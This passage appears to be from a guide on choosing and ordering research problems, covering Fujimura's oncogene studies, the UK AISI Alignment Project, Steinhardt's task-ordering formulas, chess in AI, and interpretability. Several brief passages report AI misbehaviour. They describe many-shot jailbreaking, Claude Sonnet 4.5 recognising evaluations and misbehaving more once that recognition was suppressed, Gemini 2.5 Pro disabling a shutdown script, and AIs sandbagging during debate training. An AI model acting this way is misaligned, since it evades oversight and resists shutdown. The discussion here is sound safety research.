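These changes can reverse a ranking. In the invented example, if project B has a 7% chance of success, it scores 5.65 and still ranks above project A, which scores 4.2. But suppose agents can do almost all of project A, so that the time it takes falls from 4 months to 0.2. A's score rises to 8.0 and it moves ahead of B, although researchers would learn no more from it than before.

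A researcher who chooses problems by score alone will drift toward those that agents can work on and programs can grade. But these problems need so little of her time that she can give them to agents and work on the others herself.

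## Fitting a problem to laboratories, tools and funding

Researchers can estimate how tractable a problem is, for example by giving a project a 10% chance of success. In the 1980s the American sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that scientists also make intractable problems tractable. They can do this by learning a technique, buying a material they used to make by hand, or persuading a funder to pay for another year.

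### When a problem is do-able

Fujimura studied cancer laboratories. In 1987 she called a problem *do-able* when three levels of work fit together:

- The experiment is a set of tasks that somebody has to be able to carry out.
- The laboratory has to find staff, equipment and time for the experiment alongside its other work.
- The wider world consists of the funders, colleagues, companies and other laboratories concerned with the same family of problems. Some of them have to want the result.

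According to Fujimura, Star and Gerson (1987), in *Méthodes de recherche en sociologie des sciences*, it takes more than an original idea or a new technology to make a problem do-able. Scientists also have to apply for grants, organise conferences and rework experiments that fail. Fujimura called this effort "articulating alignment". *Alignment* here means that the three levels fit together, and is unrelated to AI alignment. *Articulation* is the sociologist Anselm Strauss's term for the work of putting tasks together so that a project keeps moving.

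One of her examples is a senior scientist who studied how radiation makes cultured cells cancerous. By the early 1980s many biologists suspected that cancer starts when certain normal genes change, and he wanted to know whether radiation acts through those genes. Radiation might alter or move one of them, or damage a cell so that a virus can insert a cancer gene more easily.

At the level of the experiment, new methods for handling DNA made both ideas testable. To test the first, researchers could cut up the DNA of irradiated cells and use a *probe*, a labelled piece of matching DNA, to see whether the gene had moved. At the level of the laboratory, the scientist's group knew about radiation and cell cultures but not the new methods, so he sent a graduate student to learn them at a nearby laboratory. In the wider world, funders were paying for work on cancer genes, companies sold the materials,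 and employers wanted people with the student's new skills. The project could have failed at any of the three levels. Without funding for such work, for instance, the student's training would not have helped the project.

Fujimura also found that scientists with plenty of resources can absorb surprises, while those without have to reorganise their work and sometimes change the problem. Adele Clarke, another sociologist, found that biologists of reproduction who lacked research materials chose a single laboratory animal because it was easy to get, and based theories about harder-to-get species on it.

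### The oncogene bandwagon

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura tries to explain how a single line of research became do-able for hundreds of laboratories at once in the 1980s. Up to 1986, she interviewed scientists, students, funding officials and company managers, and observed work in university and company laboratories.

Until the mid-1970s, cancer researchers studied hormones, chemicals, radiation, viruses and the immune system, but they could not test ideas about cancer at the molecular level. Then virologists and molecular biologists proposed that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes, or *oncogenes*. Chemicals, radiation and viruses might all cause cancer by changing these genes, so researchers in each of the older specialities could ask questions about oncogenes.

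To answer it they needed *recombinant DNA* methods, which cut, join and copy DNA. These were difficult at first. Separating pieces of DNA by length in a centrifuge took what biologists called "golden hands", until a simpler technique, electrophoresis, made it routine. By 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual of step-by-step recipes, and companies sold the necessary enzymes by post. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its probes that a technician spent all day making them. The laboratory eventually gave its stocks to a non-profit collection, which supplied anyone who paid for upkeep and shipping.

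Fujimura argues that the theory and the methods spread as a package. A newcomer could learn from the theory which gene to study and why, and from the methods how to study it. A researcher described the work to her as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein that helps make cells cancerous, copy its gene, then read the gene's sequence. Different groups had different reasons to adopt the package.

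| Who joined | What they gained |
|---|---|
| Tumour virologists | A way to study human genes, after critics complained that their work on viruses had done little for human cancer |
| Molecular biologists | A way into cancer research, where they had played only a small part |
| The National Cancer Institute | A justification for the nearly $1 billion it had spent on cancer viruses, and a story for Congress |
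| Students and new researchers | Grants, clear experiments, quick publications and skills that employers wanted |
| Drug companies and suppliers | An early place in a possible market, and laboratories as customers |

Vincent DeVita, director of the National Cancer Institute, told Fujimura that he could explain oncogenes to members of Congress, but if he tried to explain molecular genetics, "they'd fall asleep on me".

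Fujimura's figures come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The NIH supported 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. It had no category for oncogenes before 1983, so some of the growth may just be existing work under a new label. But its funding for a broader category, genetic manipulation in cancer research, also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987, from $16.3 million to $194.4 million. Even in 1987, oncogene funding equaled only about 8% of what the National Cancer Institute alone spent.

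Fujimura concluded that by 1984 scientists were joining mainly because so many others had. A graduate student in immunology switched to studying an oncogene after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior scientist said that a new assistant professor needs data quickly to win a grant, so he "goes to the bandwagon, and takes one little piece of that".

The interviews are good evidence that such motives existed, but not of how common they were. The growth in funding also fits a simpler explanation, that oncogene researchers kept finding things, and both explanations are probably partly right. The probes and manuals helped the work spread, but they would have been useless if the methods hadn't worked.

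### What oncogene research achieved and what it displaced

Oncogene research did lead to treatments, though mostly long after Fujimura's study. Imatinib, which US regulators approved in 2001, blocks a protein made by an oncogene in one kind of leukaemia. In its main trial, 89% of the patients who started on it were alive five years later. Treatments based on other oncogenes were much harder to develop. Biologists found a mutated RAS gene in a human tumour in 1982, but regulators didn't approve a drug that acts directly on a mutated RAS protein until 2021. Drugs like these help only patients whose cancers have a particular change, whereas some early promoters had hoped for a common cure.

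Other research lost money or attention. DeVita said in 1983 that his institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years. He said that some of the work was no longer scientifically necessary, but also that something had to go because he expected no larger budget. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center shifted its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology. Immunologists later developed some of the most important new cancer drugs, beginning with ipilimumab in 2011. Nobody can say whether more support in the 1980s would have produced them sooner, especially since immunologists also relied on recombinant DNA methods.

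Frickel et al. use the term *undone science* for research that could benefit many people but that nobody funds or completes. One of their cases is research on environmental causes of cancer. It is hard to know how much of this neglect is due to competition from fashionable research, because unfashionable research can also lack money for other reasons. Interviews and one agency's budget can't measure how much fashionable topics crowd out others across a whole field.

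### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to make AI alignment doable for people outside the field. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the central problem into how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. These questions are still too broad to start on, so the institute divided them further, largely by method. Benjamin Hilton, its head of alignment, posted separate lists of research areas for probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, benchmark design and the later stages of training. A statistician could therefore look for a question that suits her existing tools. In a 1983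 review, the virologist J. Michael Bishop similarly proposed research linking oncogenes to medical genetics, epidemiology and evolutionary biology.

The programme supplies resources that a university group may lack. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business provides free computing credits (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). Grant holders also get mentoring from the institute's scientists (Computer Weekly, *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*).

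Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies could apply. The advisory board suggests the range of people the institute hoped to attract. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the UK's science ministry (DSIT), lists its members, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neuroscience. Like ARC's public contest, the programme lets people work on alignment without first joining an alignment organisation.

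Funders have their own reasons for wanting results. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the British government as saying that a solution would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". OpenAI gave $7.5 million, and its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says the company wanted to support independent and conceptual work outside the leading AI companies. A government that wants people to use AI and a company that sells it can both support the same theorist, much as Congress and the tumour virologists could both support oncogene research.

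Unlike the oncogene bandwagon, the programme has no single package. Oncogene researchers could order the same probes and follow the same recipes, while a game theorist and a cognitive scientist with alignment grants may share neither a theory nor a method. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". This breadth makes it less likely that everyone will make the same mistake, but harder for one group to build on another's results.

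According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. Once a project starts, the institute normally pays each month for work already done, provided the researchers report on agreed milestones.

Milestones let very different projects share one set of rules, but researchers may reach them without learning much about alignment. Suppose a theorist receives a grant to study *debate*, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. She might promise a definition by month three, a proof for a simple case by month six and a general theorem by month twelve. She could deliver all three on time even if real AI systems don't meet her theorem's assumptions. The sponsor could use its four weeks to catch this early by asking her to test the assumptions on a real model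 first.

### Does a good fit mean the work matters?

Fujimura found that many newcomers chose oncogenes whether or not the work would lead to a cure, and she did not claim that do-able problems are the ones that matter. The researcher who described his work as a series of obvious steps told her, "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information." She reports that the radiation laboratory gained a trained student and a new line of research from its project, but she does not report whether radiation turned out to act through oncogenes.

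This reflects the view of Fujimura and her colleagues that, when scientists disagree about a strange result, sociologists should describe how the scientists settle it and not take sides. That approach makes sense for explaining how people behave, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a problem, who needs to know which side is likely to be right.

The National Cancer Institute's earlier virus programme was do-able for years but did not explain human cancer as its sponsors had hoped. From 1964 it funded a search based on the idea that viruses cause many human cancers. It had the money, laboratories and methods it needed, and virologists found virus genes that caused tumours in laboratory animals. But when Fujimura wrote, researchers had not traced any naturally occurring tumour to those genes. The programme did help lead virologists to the related genes in normal cells, though nobody had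 planned it for that purpose.

Fit is also easy to recognise in hindsight. If the only evidence that the three levels fit is that the work got done, the fit can't explain why it got done. A researcher who uses fit to choose a problem has to check each level beforehand, asking whether anyone can run the experiment, who in the laboratory would do it, and who would pay for the second year. Fujimura studied a line of research that had already succeeded in attracting people, so her study can't show how often research with a promising fit fails. She left it to further research whether such packages matter as much elsewhere.

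A good fit with funders and journals can lead researchers away from the central problem. For *Portfolios of Worth* (2018), Rushforth, Franssen and de Rijcke spent six weeks with each of two groups working on rare diseases at a Dutch medical centre. The groups used the diseases mostly as models for questions in immunology and genetics, and patients figured little in their work. Publications in prestigious journals brought grants and promotions, while research of direct use to patients did not yet bring comparable rewards. The centre's managers argued that measures like journal rankings had drawn scientists away from improving people's health. Both groups had do-able problems and good reasons to continue with them, though a study of two groups at one hospital can't establish how common this pattern is.

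Funders can also push researchers towards the central problem. Tumour virologists turned to genes in human cells partly because reviewers criticised the virus programme and its budget shrank. Whether fit brings researchers closer to the central problem therefore depends on what funders ask for and whether they can tell if they got it. Cancer funders can eventually count how many patients survive, but alignment funders can't measure outcomes for AI systems that don't exist yet, so they have to rely more on judgement.

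Pieces of research may not fit back together, even if each is useful. *The Articulation of Project Work* (Strauss, 1988) describes a large, well-funded AI research programme that another sociologist, Leigh Star, had studied. Its members would take a problem from the main project, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it. Restoring it could be difficult because they had a lot of freedom and only the final goal was clear. The Alignment Project has some 60 groups with different methods, so its mentors face the same task on a larger scale. A group can show in its milestone reports that it finished what it planned, but somebody still has to try the result on a working AI system.

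## Deciding which part to work on first

Many research plans have several parts that must all succeed. A proof may depend on three intermediate results, for example, or a system may have to be both fast and accurate. The order in which researchers attempt the parts affects how much time they spend before finding out that a plan doesn't work, though it doesn't change the plan's chance of success.

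### Sorting tasks by risk and time

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes that he used to begin with the easiest part of a project. He would finish the easy parts, hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard one, and have to scrap the plan and most of his work.

Steinhardt's rule is to start with the task that gives the most information per unit of time. This is not always the hardest task, because a task can seem hard either because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. A long calculation of a familiar kind is hard only in the second sense, so Steinhardt would leave it for later. He would first do a quick task that he has never tried, because it could show early on that the plan won't work.

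His main example has two tasks. The easy one takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while the hard one takes 240 minutes and has a 40% chance. Suppose a failure shows only at the end of a task. If you start with the easy task, you spend 30 minutes on it and go on to the hard one 90% of the time. The expected totals are

$$\text{easy first: } 30 + 0.9 \times 240 = 246 \text{ minutes}$$

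$$\text{hard first: } 240 + 0.4 \times 30 = 252 \text{ minutes}$$

The easy task should therefore go first. If the hard task took only 120 minutes, it should go first instead, because the total would be 132 minutes rather than 138.

Steinhardt thought this method was impractical for longer lists, because ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders. But you can find the best order by comparing two neighbours at a time. Let tasks $a$ and $b$ have success chances $p_a$ and $p_b$ and take times $T_a$ and $T_b$. Swapping them makes no difference to the tasks before them. It makes no difference to the tasks after them either, because you reach those only if $a$ and $b$ both succeed. So $a$ should come first if

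$$T_a + p_a T_b < T_b + p_b T_a, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \frac{1-p_a}{T_a} > \frac{1-p_b}{T_b}.$$

If a task with a lower $(1-p)/T$ comes directly before one with a higher $(1-p)/T$, swapping them improves the list, so the best list runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. In the example, the ratio is 0.1/30, or about 0.0033, for the easy task and 0.6/240, or 0.0025, for the hard one.

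The rule is older than Steinhardt's essay. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits it to three separate publications from the 1960s. The rule gives the cheapest order for testing the components of a machine that works only if every component does.

Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks well makes research two to three times as efficient. His examples show smaller gains. In the first, the right order saves six minutes out of 252. Another has a 12-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a 2-hour task with a 65% chance. Doing the short one first cuts the expected total from 13.8 hours to 9.8. A larger gain requires tasks that differ even more. He also reports making little progress for over a year before working this way, then finishing a project every four months on average, though he had made other changes too.

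### When failure can show at any moment

Researchers often notice a fatal problem partway through a task. Steinhardt's second method assumes that a failure is equally likely to show in every minute of work. If failures arrive at a rate $\lambda$, the chance of getting through $T$ minutes without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This has to equal the task's success chance $p$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{T}.$$

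Tasks with the highest rate go first. The rate is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task now goes before the easy one.

The order reverses because the hard task, when it fails, now does so after about 102 minutes on average instead of four hours. This cuts its expected time from 240 minutes to 157, while the task is still far more likely than the easy one to end the project. The easy task rarely fails, so its expected time only falls from 30 minutes to 28.5. The expected total is now 168.5 minutes with the hard task first and 169.9 with the easy one first.

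Both formulas divide the chance of failure by the time you expect to spend on the task. For the hard task under the second assumption, that is 0.6/157, which is again 0.0038. The first assumption suits an experiment that gives no result until it finishes, and the second suits a proof in which an obstacle could turn up on any day.

Students at Stanford learn a simpler version that the computer scientist Michael Bernstein calls *vectoring*, which means finding the biggest uncertainty in a project and reducing it first. Miranda (2026) teaches it together with *velocity*, the speed at which a researcher reduces risk after choosing a direction. Steinhardt's formulas also use speed to choose the direction, so a smaller risk can go first if it takes much less time to check.

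### Testing a part before doing it

Researchers can save more time by *de-risking*, which means finding a quick way to learn whether a task is feasible before doing it. Steinhardt recommends de-risking every part as far as possible before carrying out the plan. Suppose a researcher has to prepare a large dataset before she can train a model on it. She can first download a few thousand examples, read some of them and calculate a few statistics. She may then find out that the dataset is unsuitable before she has done most of the work. Fischbach's go/no-go experiment has the same purpose.

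In the formulas, such a test is a task of its own. Suppose a 20-minute test would expose two-thirds of the failures in Steinhardt's hard task and would never reject a task that was going to succeed. The test ends the project 40% of the time, so its ratio is 0.4/20, or 0.02, and it goes first. The hard task now has a 67% chance of success if the test doesn't end the project, and its ratio drops to 0.0014, so it goes last. The expected total is

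$$20 + 0.6 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 240 \approx 168 \text{ minutes},$$

compared with 246 without the test.

In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez describe two ways they work on alignment experiments. In "de-risk mode" they write rough code to answer one question quickly, and they switch to careful engineering once an idea looks sound. Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He used about 50 lines of code for the first test of *many-shot jailbreaking*. This technique gets around a model's safety training by including many examples in the prompt of an AI granting harmful requests. Hughes and Perez warn that rough code often contains bugs, which researchers may find only when they rewrite it, so an early success needs checking.

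Suppose one of a system's three components is difficult to build. As another quick test, a researcher can temporarily replace it with a fake that uses information the real one won't have, such as the correct answers. The resulting score is a *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the system could do if that component were perfect. If the ceiling is too low, she needn't build the component. But if her main doubt is whether anyone can build it well, she learns more by building it and faking the other two.

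A *baseline* is the score of a simple existing method, and a new method should score between the baseline and the ceiling. In weak-to-strong supervision, the performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between the two the student closes.

Theorists can look for counterexamples to the intermediate claims a proof depends on. One counterexample rules out the proof, even if the final result is true. Christiano uses failure stories in the same way to rule out alignment algorithms.

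### What one failed attempt rules out

A failed experiment usually rules out much less than a counterexample does. Steinhardt compares research to searching a branching tree. If an approach has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, it has 1,000 versions. A researcher who could check each step separately would need at most 30 trials, but often nothing works until all three steps are right. In that case, a failed attempt rules out only one of the 1,000 versions.

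Suppose a researcher gives an approach a 50% chance of working in some form, and expects that if it does, 10 of its 1,000 versions will succeed. If she tries one version at random and it fails, her estimate that the approach can work should fall only to 49.7%. If she had expected 300 versions to succeed, it should fall to 41%.

Steinhardt asks why an attempt failed, because the same reason may apply to hundreds of versions of an approach. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, and later realised that he could have seen this from the data he had after a couple of weeks. He doesn't think losing enthusiasm for an idea rules it out, but he considers pessimism a good reason to try to show that the idea can't work.

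For example, if Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 4 failed because of single-letter answers, it ruled out one version of the approach but left most of it open.

In the formulas, a part therefore counts as failed when researchers have good reason to think it can't be done. The time for that part has to include enough attempts to find that out.

### Whether to start with the hardest part of alignment

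Some alignment researchers argue for starting with the hardest part of the central problem. Suppose a research agenda has parts A, B and C, and fails if any one of them fails. Work on A is then wasted if nobody can solve C. But when C looks nearly impossible, people are tempted to work on A, especially if it gives quick results and a steady feeling of progress.

*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* advises researchers to identify the hard parts and focus on them, which it says can save several years. It describes a hard part as a constraint that people repeatedly run into and have no idea how to get past, so a problem that seems fairly solvable probably isn't a hard part.

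In 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most research plans avoid one hard part of the alignment problem. He expects that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on, and that its alignment won't extend with them. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. A plan to train AI systems to be truthful, for example, doesn't help with this problem unless truthfulness is more likely than other traits to survive the change. Soares said that solving this problem was necessary but not sufficient, and he also endorsed work on other real problems.

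Some of the researchers whose plans he discussed thought a sharp left turn was unlikely, and one put the chance that his overall view was right at perhaps 20%. If these researchers started with what they considered the hardest part, they would work on a different part of the problem.

Others reply that if A and B are manageable and nobody knows how to begin on C, researchers should first ask three questions:

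- Is there any reason to think the whole problem can be solved, even in principle?
- Can they get most of the value without solving the hardest part?
- Is it cheap to check whether their approaches to the easier parts will work?

On this view, they should start with C if the answers are yes, no and no, but that combination is rare. For example, a company building a booking app for nurseries might want every parent to see an up-to-date calendar at all times, even when the network fails. Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee this. But serious network failures are rare, and a slightly outdated calendar is usually good enough, so the company should work on attracting parents and checking the nurseries' licences instead.

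The comparison fails if alignment is all or nothing. A company can make money with an app that mostly works, but someone who expects a single misaligned system to take control of the world won't be satisfied with 90% of a solution. People who think no single system could do that have more reason to value partial solutions.

Having AI do the remaining research might deliver much of the value early. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith uses the term *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* objects that a system able to produce 100,000 hours of useful research in a couple of months would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. If so, people would have to solve the hard part before getting that help. Anthropic's agents have already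 helped with failures that a program could score, but Carlsmith's milestone also includes research that nobody knows how to score.

The best order also depends on whether the parts are all necessary or are alternatives. If one success is enough, the option with the highest $p/T$ should go first, which favors likely and quick options, according to *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025). If either of Steinhardt's two tasks would do, starting with the easy one takes 30 + 0.1 × 240 = 54 minutes on average, compared with 258 minutes for starting with the hard one. Someone who sees alignment methods as layers that can make up for each other's gaps therefore has good reason to begin with the easy ones.

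### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that the parts succeed or fail independently. In alignment, several parts may rely on the same assumption, such as that a model isn't hiding what it knows, so if one part fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Ünlüyurt reports that when results depend on each other, there is probably no fast method for finding the best order, although one method guarantees an expected effort of at most four times the minimum. A researcher can also revise her estimates after each result, and she may have good reason to begin with an easy part if it will teach her something about the hard one.

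The probabilities are also guesses. Steinhardt calls his own numbers "completely made up" and sorts chances of success into rough groups. He estimates times better, with an average error of about 30% after practice. Small errors do little harm because they change the order only when two ratios are close, and then the wrong order wastes little time. In his first example, the order would reverse if the easy task's chance of success were 93% instead of 90%, but with the original figures the wrong order wastes only six minutes. A researcher loses far more time if she thinks a part is nearly certain to succeed when it will probably fail.

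The third problem is that a finished part may be valuable even if the plan fails. Agnetis, Leus and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem*, study a machine that earns a reward $r$ for each job it completes and stops for good at the first failure. The best order is to sort by

$$\frac{p\,r}{1-p},$$

highest first. If the rewards are equal, the safest job goes first. A doctoral student who can publish each finished part, and who has to stop at the first failure, is in much the same position. With Steinhardt's two tasks, she would finish 0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26 parts on average by starting with the easy one, and 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76 by starting with the hard one. The hard part would have to be worth more than 13.5 times as much as the easy one to go first.

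### A three-part agenda with invented numbers

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI honest. The training has to reward honest answers, which requires suitable debate rules and reliable human judgement. Researchers also need evidence that the AI isn't deliberately avoiding some winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such evidence "a major gap", and expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet.

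The following agenda is loosely based on theirs, but all the numbers are invented. It succeeds only if all three parts succeed, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%.

| Part | Chance of success | Months | $(1-p)/T$ | $-\ln(p)/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: debate rules under which honesty wins | 80% | 6 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| B: reliable human judges | 50% | 10 | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| C: evidence that the AI isn't holding back | 20% | 20 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

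The best order depends on when failures show and on whether finished parts have value of their own. If researchers stop at the first failure, the averages are:

| Order | Months, if failure shows at the end | Months, if it can show at any time | Parts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 22.0 | 15.1 | **1.28** |
| B, C, A | **20.6** | 12.7 | 0.68 |
| C, B, A | 22.6 | **11.9** | 0.38 |

Starting with the hardest part is best only in the middle column. In the first column it is the worst of the three orders, because a failed attempt at C always takes 20 months.

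Suppose researchers can test C first, perhaps by training a small model to hold back deliberately and checking whether their method detects it. The test takes two months and exposes three-quarters of the ways C could fail. If failures show only at the end of each part, the best order is now the test, then B, A and C, and the expected time falls from 20.6 months to 10.4. The researchers deal with the greatest risk first but leave most of the work on C until last. If the test wrongly rejected a quarter of the methods that would have worked, the agenda's chance of success would fall from 8% to 6%.

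Several teams could also work on the parts at the same time. UK AISI's alignment team recommends this for many subproblems, and *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team divides a broad safety claim into pieces so that this is possible. In the invented agenda without the test, three teams that all stopped as soon as one failed would use 28.4 months of work on average, compared with 20.6 for one team working in the best order. But they could finish a successful agenda in 20 months instead of 36. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues proved that, in their model, a deadline is the only reason to run tests at the same time. Alignment researchers may well have a deadline, since developers keep releasing more capable systems.

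AI agents can change the order by shortening some parts more than others. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa argued that AI was quickly taking over well-specified technical work but would only about double the speed of turning a vague concern into a precise question. Africa also expected well-specified theory to lag behind experiments by 6 to 12 months. The theorems that AI models proved in October 2026 suggest a shorter lag for problems already stated precisely. If agents cut part A from six months to one and left the other parts unchanged, A's ratio would rise from 0.033 to 0.2, and A would go first even though it is the easiest part.

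## Telling when an entry point no longer serves the main problem

Researchers can solve the smaller problem they chose and find that the central problem is as hard as before. They may take years to notice, because their scores keep rising and journals keep accepting their papers. Alignment researchers are especially prone to this because they can't yet test their results on the systems that worry them most.

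One reason an entry point can stop serving the main problem is the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to study whatever is easy to see or measure, whether or not the answer is likely to be there. The name comes from an old joke about a man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Starting under the streetlight can still be sensible. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's December 2025 article *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends it because you will find the keys faster if they are there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp, which takes two minutes to search, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, which takes an hour. Trying the lamp first takes 2 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 minutes on average, while trying the park first takes just over 60. The man's only mistake would be to stay under the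 lamp after he has searched there. Researchers are more tempted to stay, because work on the tractable problem nearly always produces something they can publish.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified the expensive computer time he spent on chess by calling chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds fast and needs little room. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) examines why AI researchers took up the comparison. Chess has exact rules and a clear goal, and Claude Shannon had judged it neither trivial nor too difficult. People also regarded it as a test of intellect. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

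The practices surrounding the game also made it attractive to researchers. Players already recorded their moves in a standard notation, so programmers had a large supply of past games. Rating systems measured playing strength, and tournaments showed which program was best. Researchers working on language had no comparable way to show progress, which mattered when funders were losing patience with AI in the 1970s.

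Shannon expected his practical program, which examined every legal move to a fixed depth, to be slow and weak. He preferred a program that would examine only promising moves, as people do. With 40 legal moves per position, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, requires examining $40^6$, or about 4.1 billion, lines of play. A program that considered only five moves per position could look nearly 14 moves ahead by examining the same number of lines. But it would go wrong whenever the best move was not among its five, and the early programs sometimes threw out good moves. Around 1969 programmers began to examine every move and rely on faster computers, and their programs improved.

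In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions per second. The match showed that a machine can play world-class chess without anything like general intelligence, which many people had doubted. It taught people very little about how human players choose their moves, or how a machine could deal with a problem whose options nobody can list. Kasparov later wrote that AI researchers were dismayed to find that the job had required no profound insight.

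John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought the researchers had themselves to blame. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared them to geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three abilities that people use in chess and that programs would need for harder problems:

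- People pick out a few promising moves. Programs could manage without this in chess, but in Go a player can have 361 possible moves.
- People remember that a move was bad in a similar position. The programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves, millions of times each.
- People divide the board into areas, study each one and then consider how they interact. McCarthy thought they would play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, where the programs could not search deeply.

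In a 1989 draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy predicted that known techniques and faster hardware could beat the world champion within ten years. He said the science was suffering because tournaments rewarded whatever would work in the next one to three years, and because competitors and companies had reasons to keep their methods secret. He proposed that judges choose difficult positions and that the winner be the program that found the answer after examining the fewest possibilities. In 1997 he suggested tournaments with one second per move on identical computers.

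The AI researcher Richard Sutton drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that building human knowledge into programs helps in the short term, but that methods that can use more computing power do better in the long run. Deep Blue is one of his examples. If he is right, work on chess did produce a general lesson, but many researchers were too disappointed to learn it.

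Later results gave both Sutton and McCarthy some support. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone, and the same method learned Go and the Japanese game shogi. Training it took enormous computing power, as Sutton would expect. But during a game it searched selectively, which McCarthy had wanted programs to do again. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program that it beat. AlphaZero gave less support to McCarthy's view that dividing the board into areas was absolutely necessary in Go, since it has no separate step for that.

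AlphaZero made computer chess useful for research again, though Ensmenger had concluded in 2011 that chess, unlike the fruit fly, had no second period of usefulness as a research tool. The game had not changed, but researchers were now using it to test whether one method could learn several games, which they could not determine from a chess rating alone.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

The most ambitious goal of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is to reverse-engineer a network completely, turning its billions of numbers into a description of the steps it follows. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, pursued this for years and announced in December 2025 that it had abandoned the goal.

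Much of its evidence came from *sparse autoencoders*. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list, $x$, as a much longer list $f$ in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry stands for a single concept. The second network then rebuilds the original list from $f$ as well as it can. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, a typical training procedure minimises

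$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the list, the second penalises using many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether researchers have learned anything about the model.

During the first half of 2024, the team mostly tried to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without using more entries. It succeeded, but nobody could tell what a smaller error meant, and Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much in those months. The team learned more when it tried to put the autoencoders to use. Its prediction that a detector built on a few entries would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector was mostly wrong. But the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as internal signs of whether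 a model knows any facts about a person the user has named.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded its internal activity on one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model worked:

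$$h' = h-\alpha\,(h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{user}}).$$

Here $h$ is the model's normal activity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind accepts that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, but doubts it.

Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

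### Choosing a task that tracks the goal

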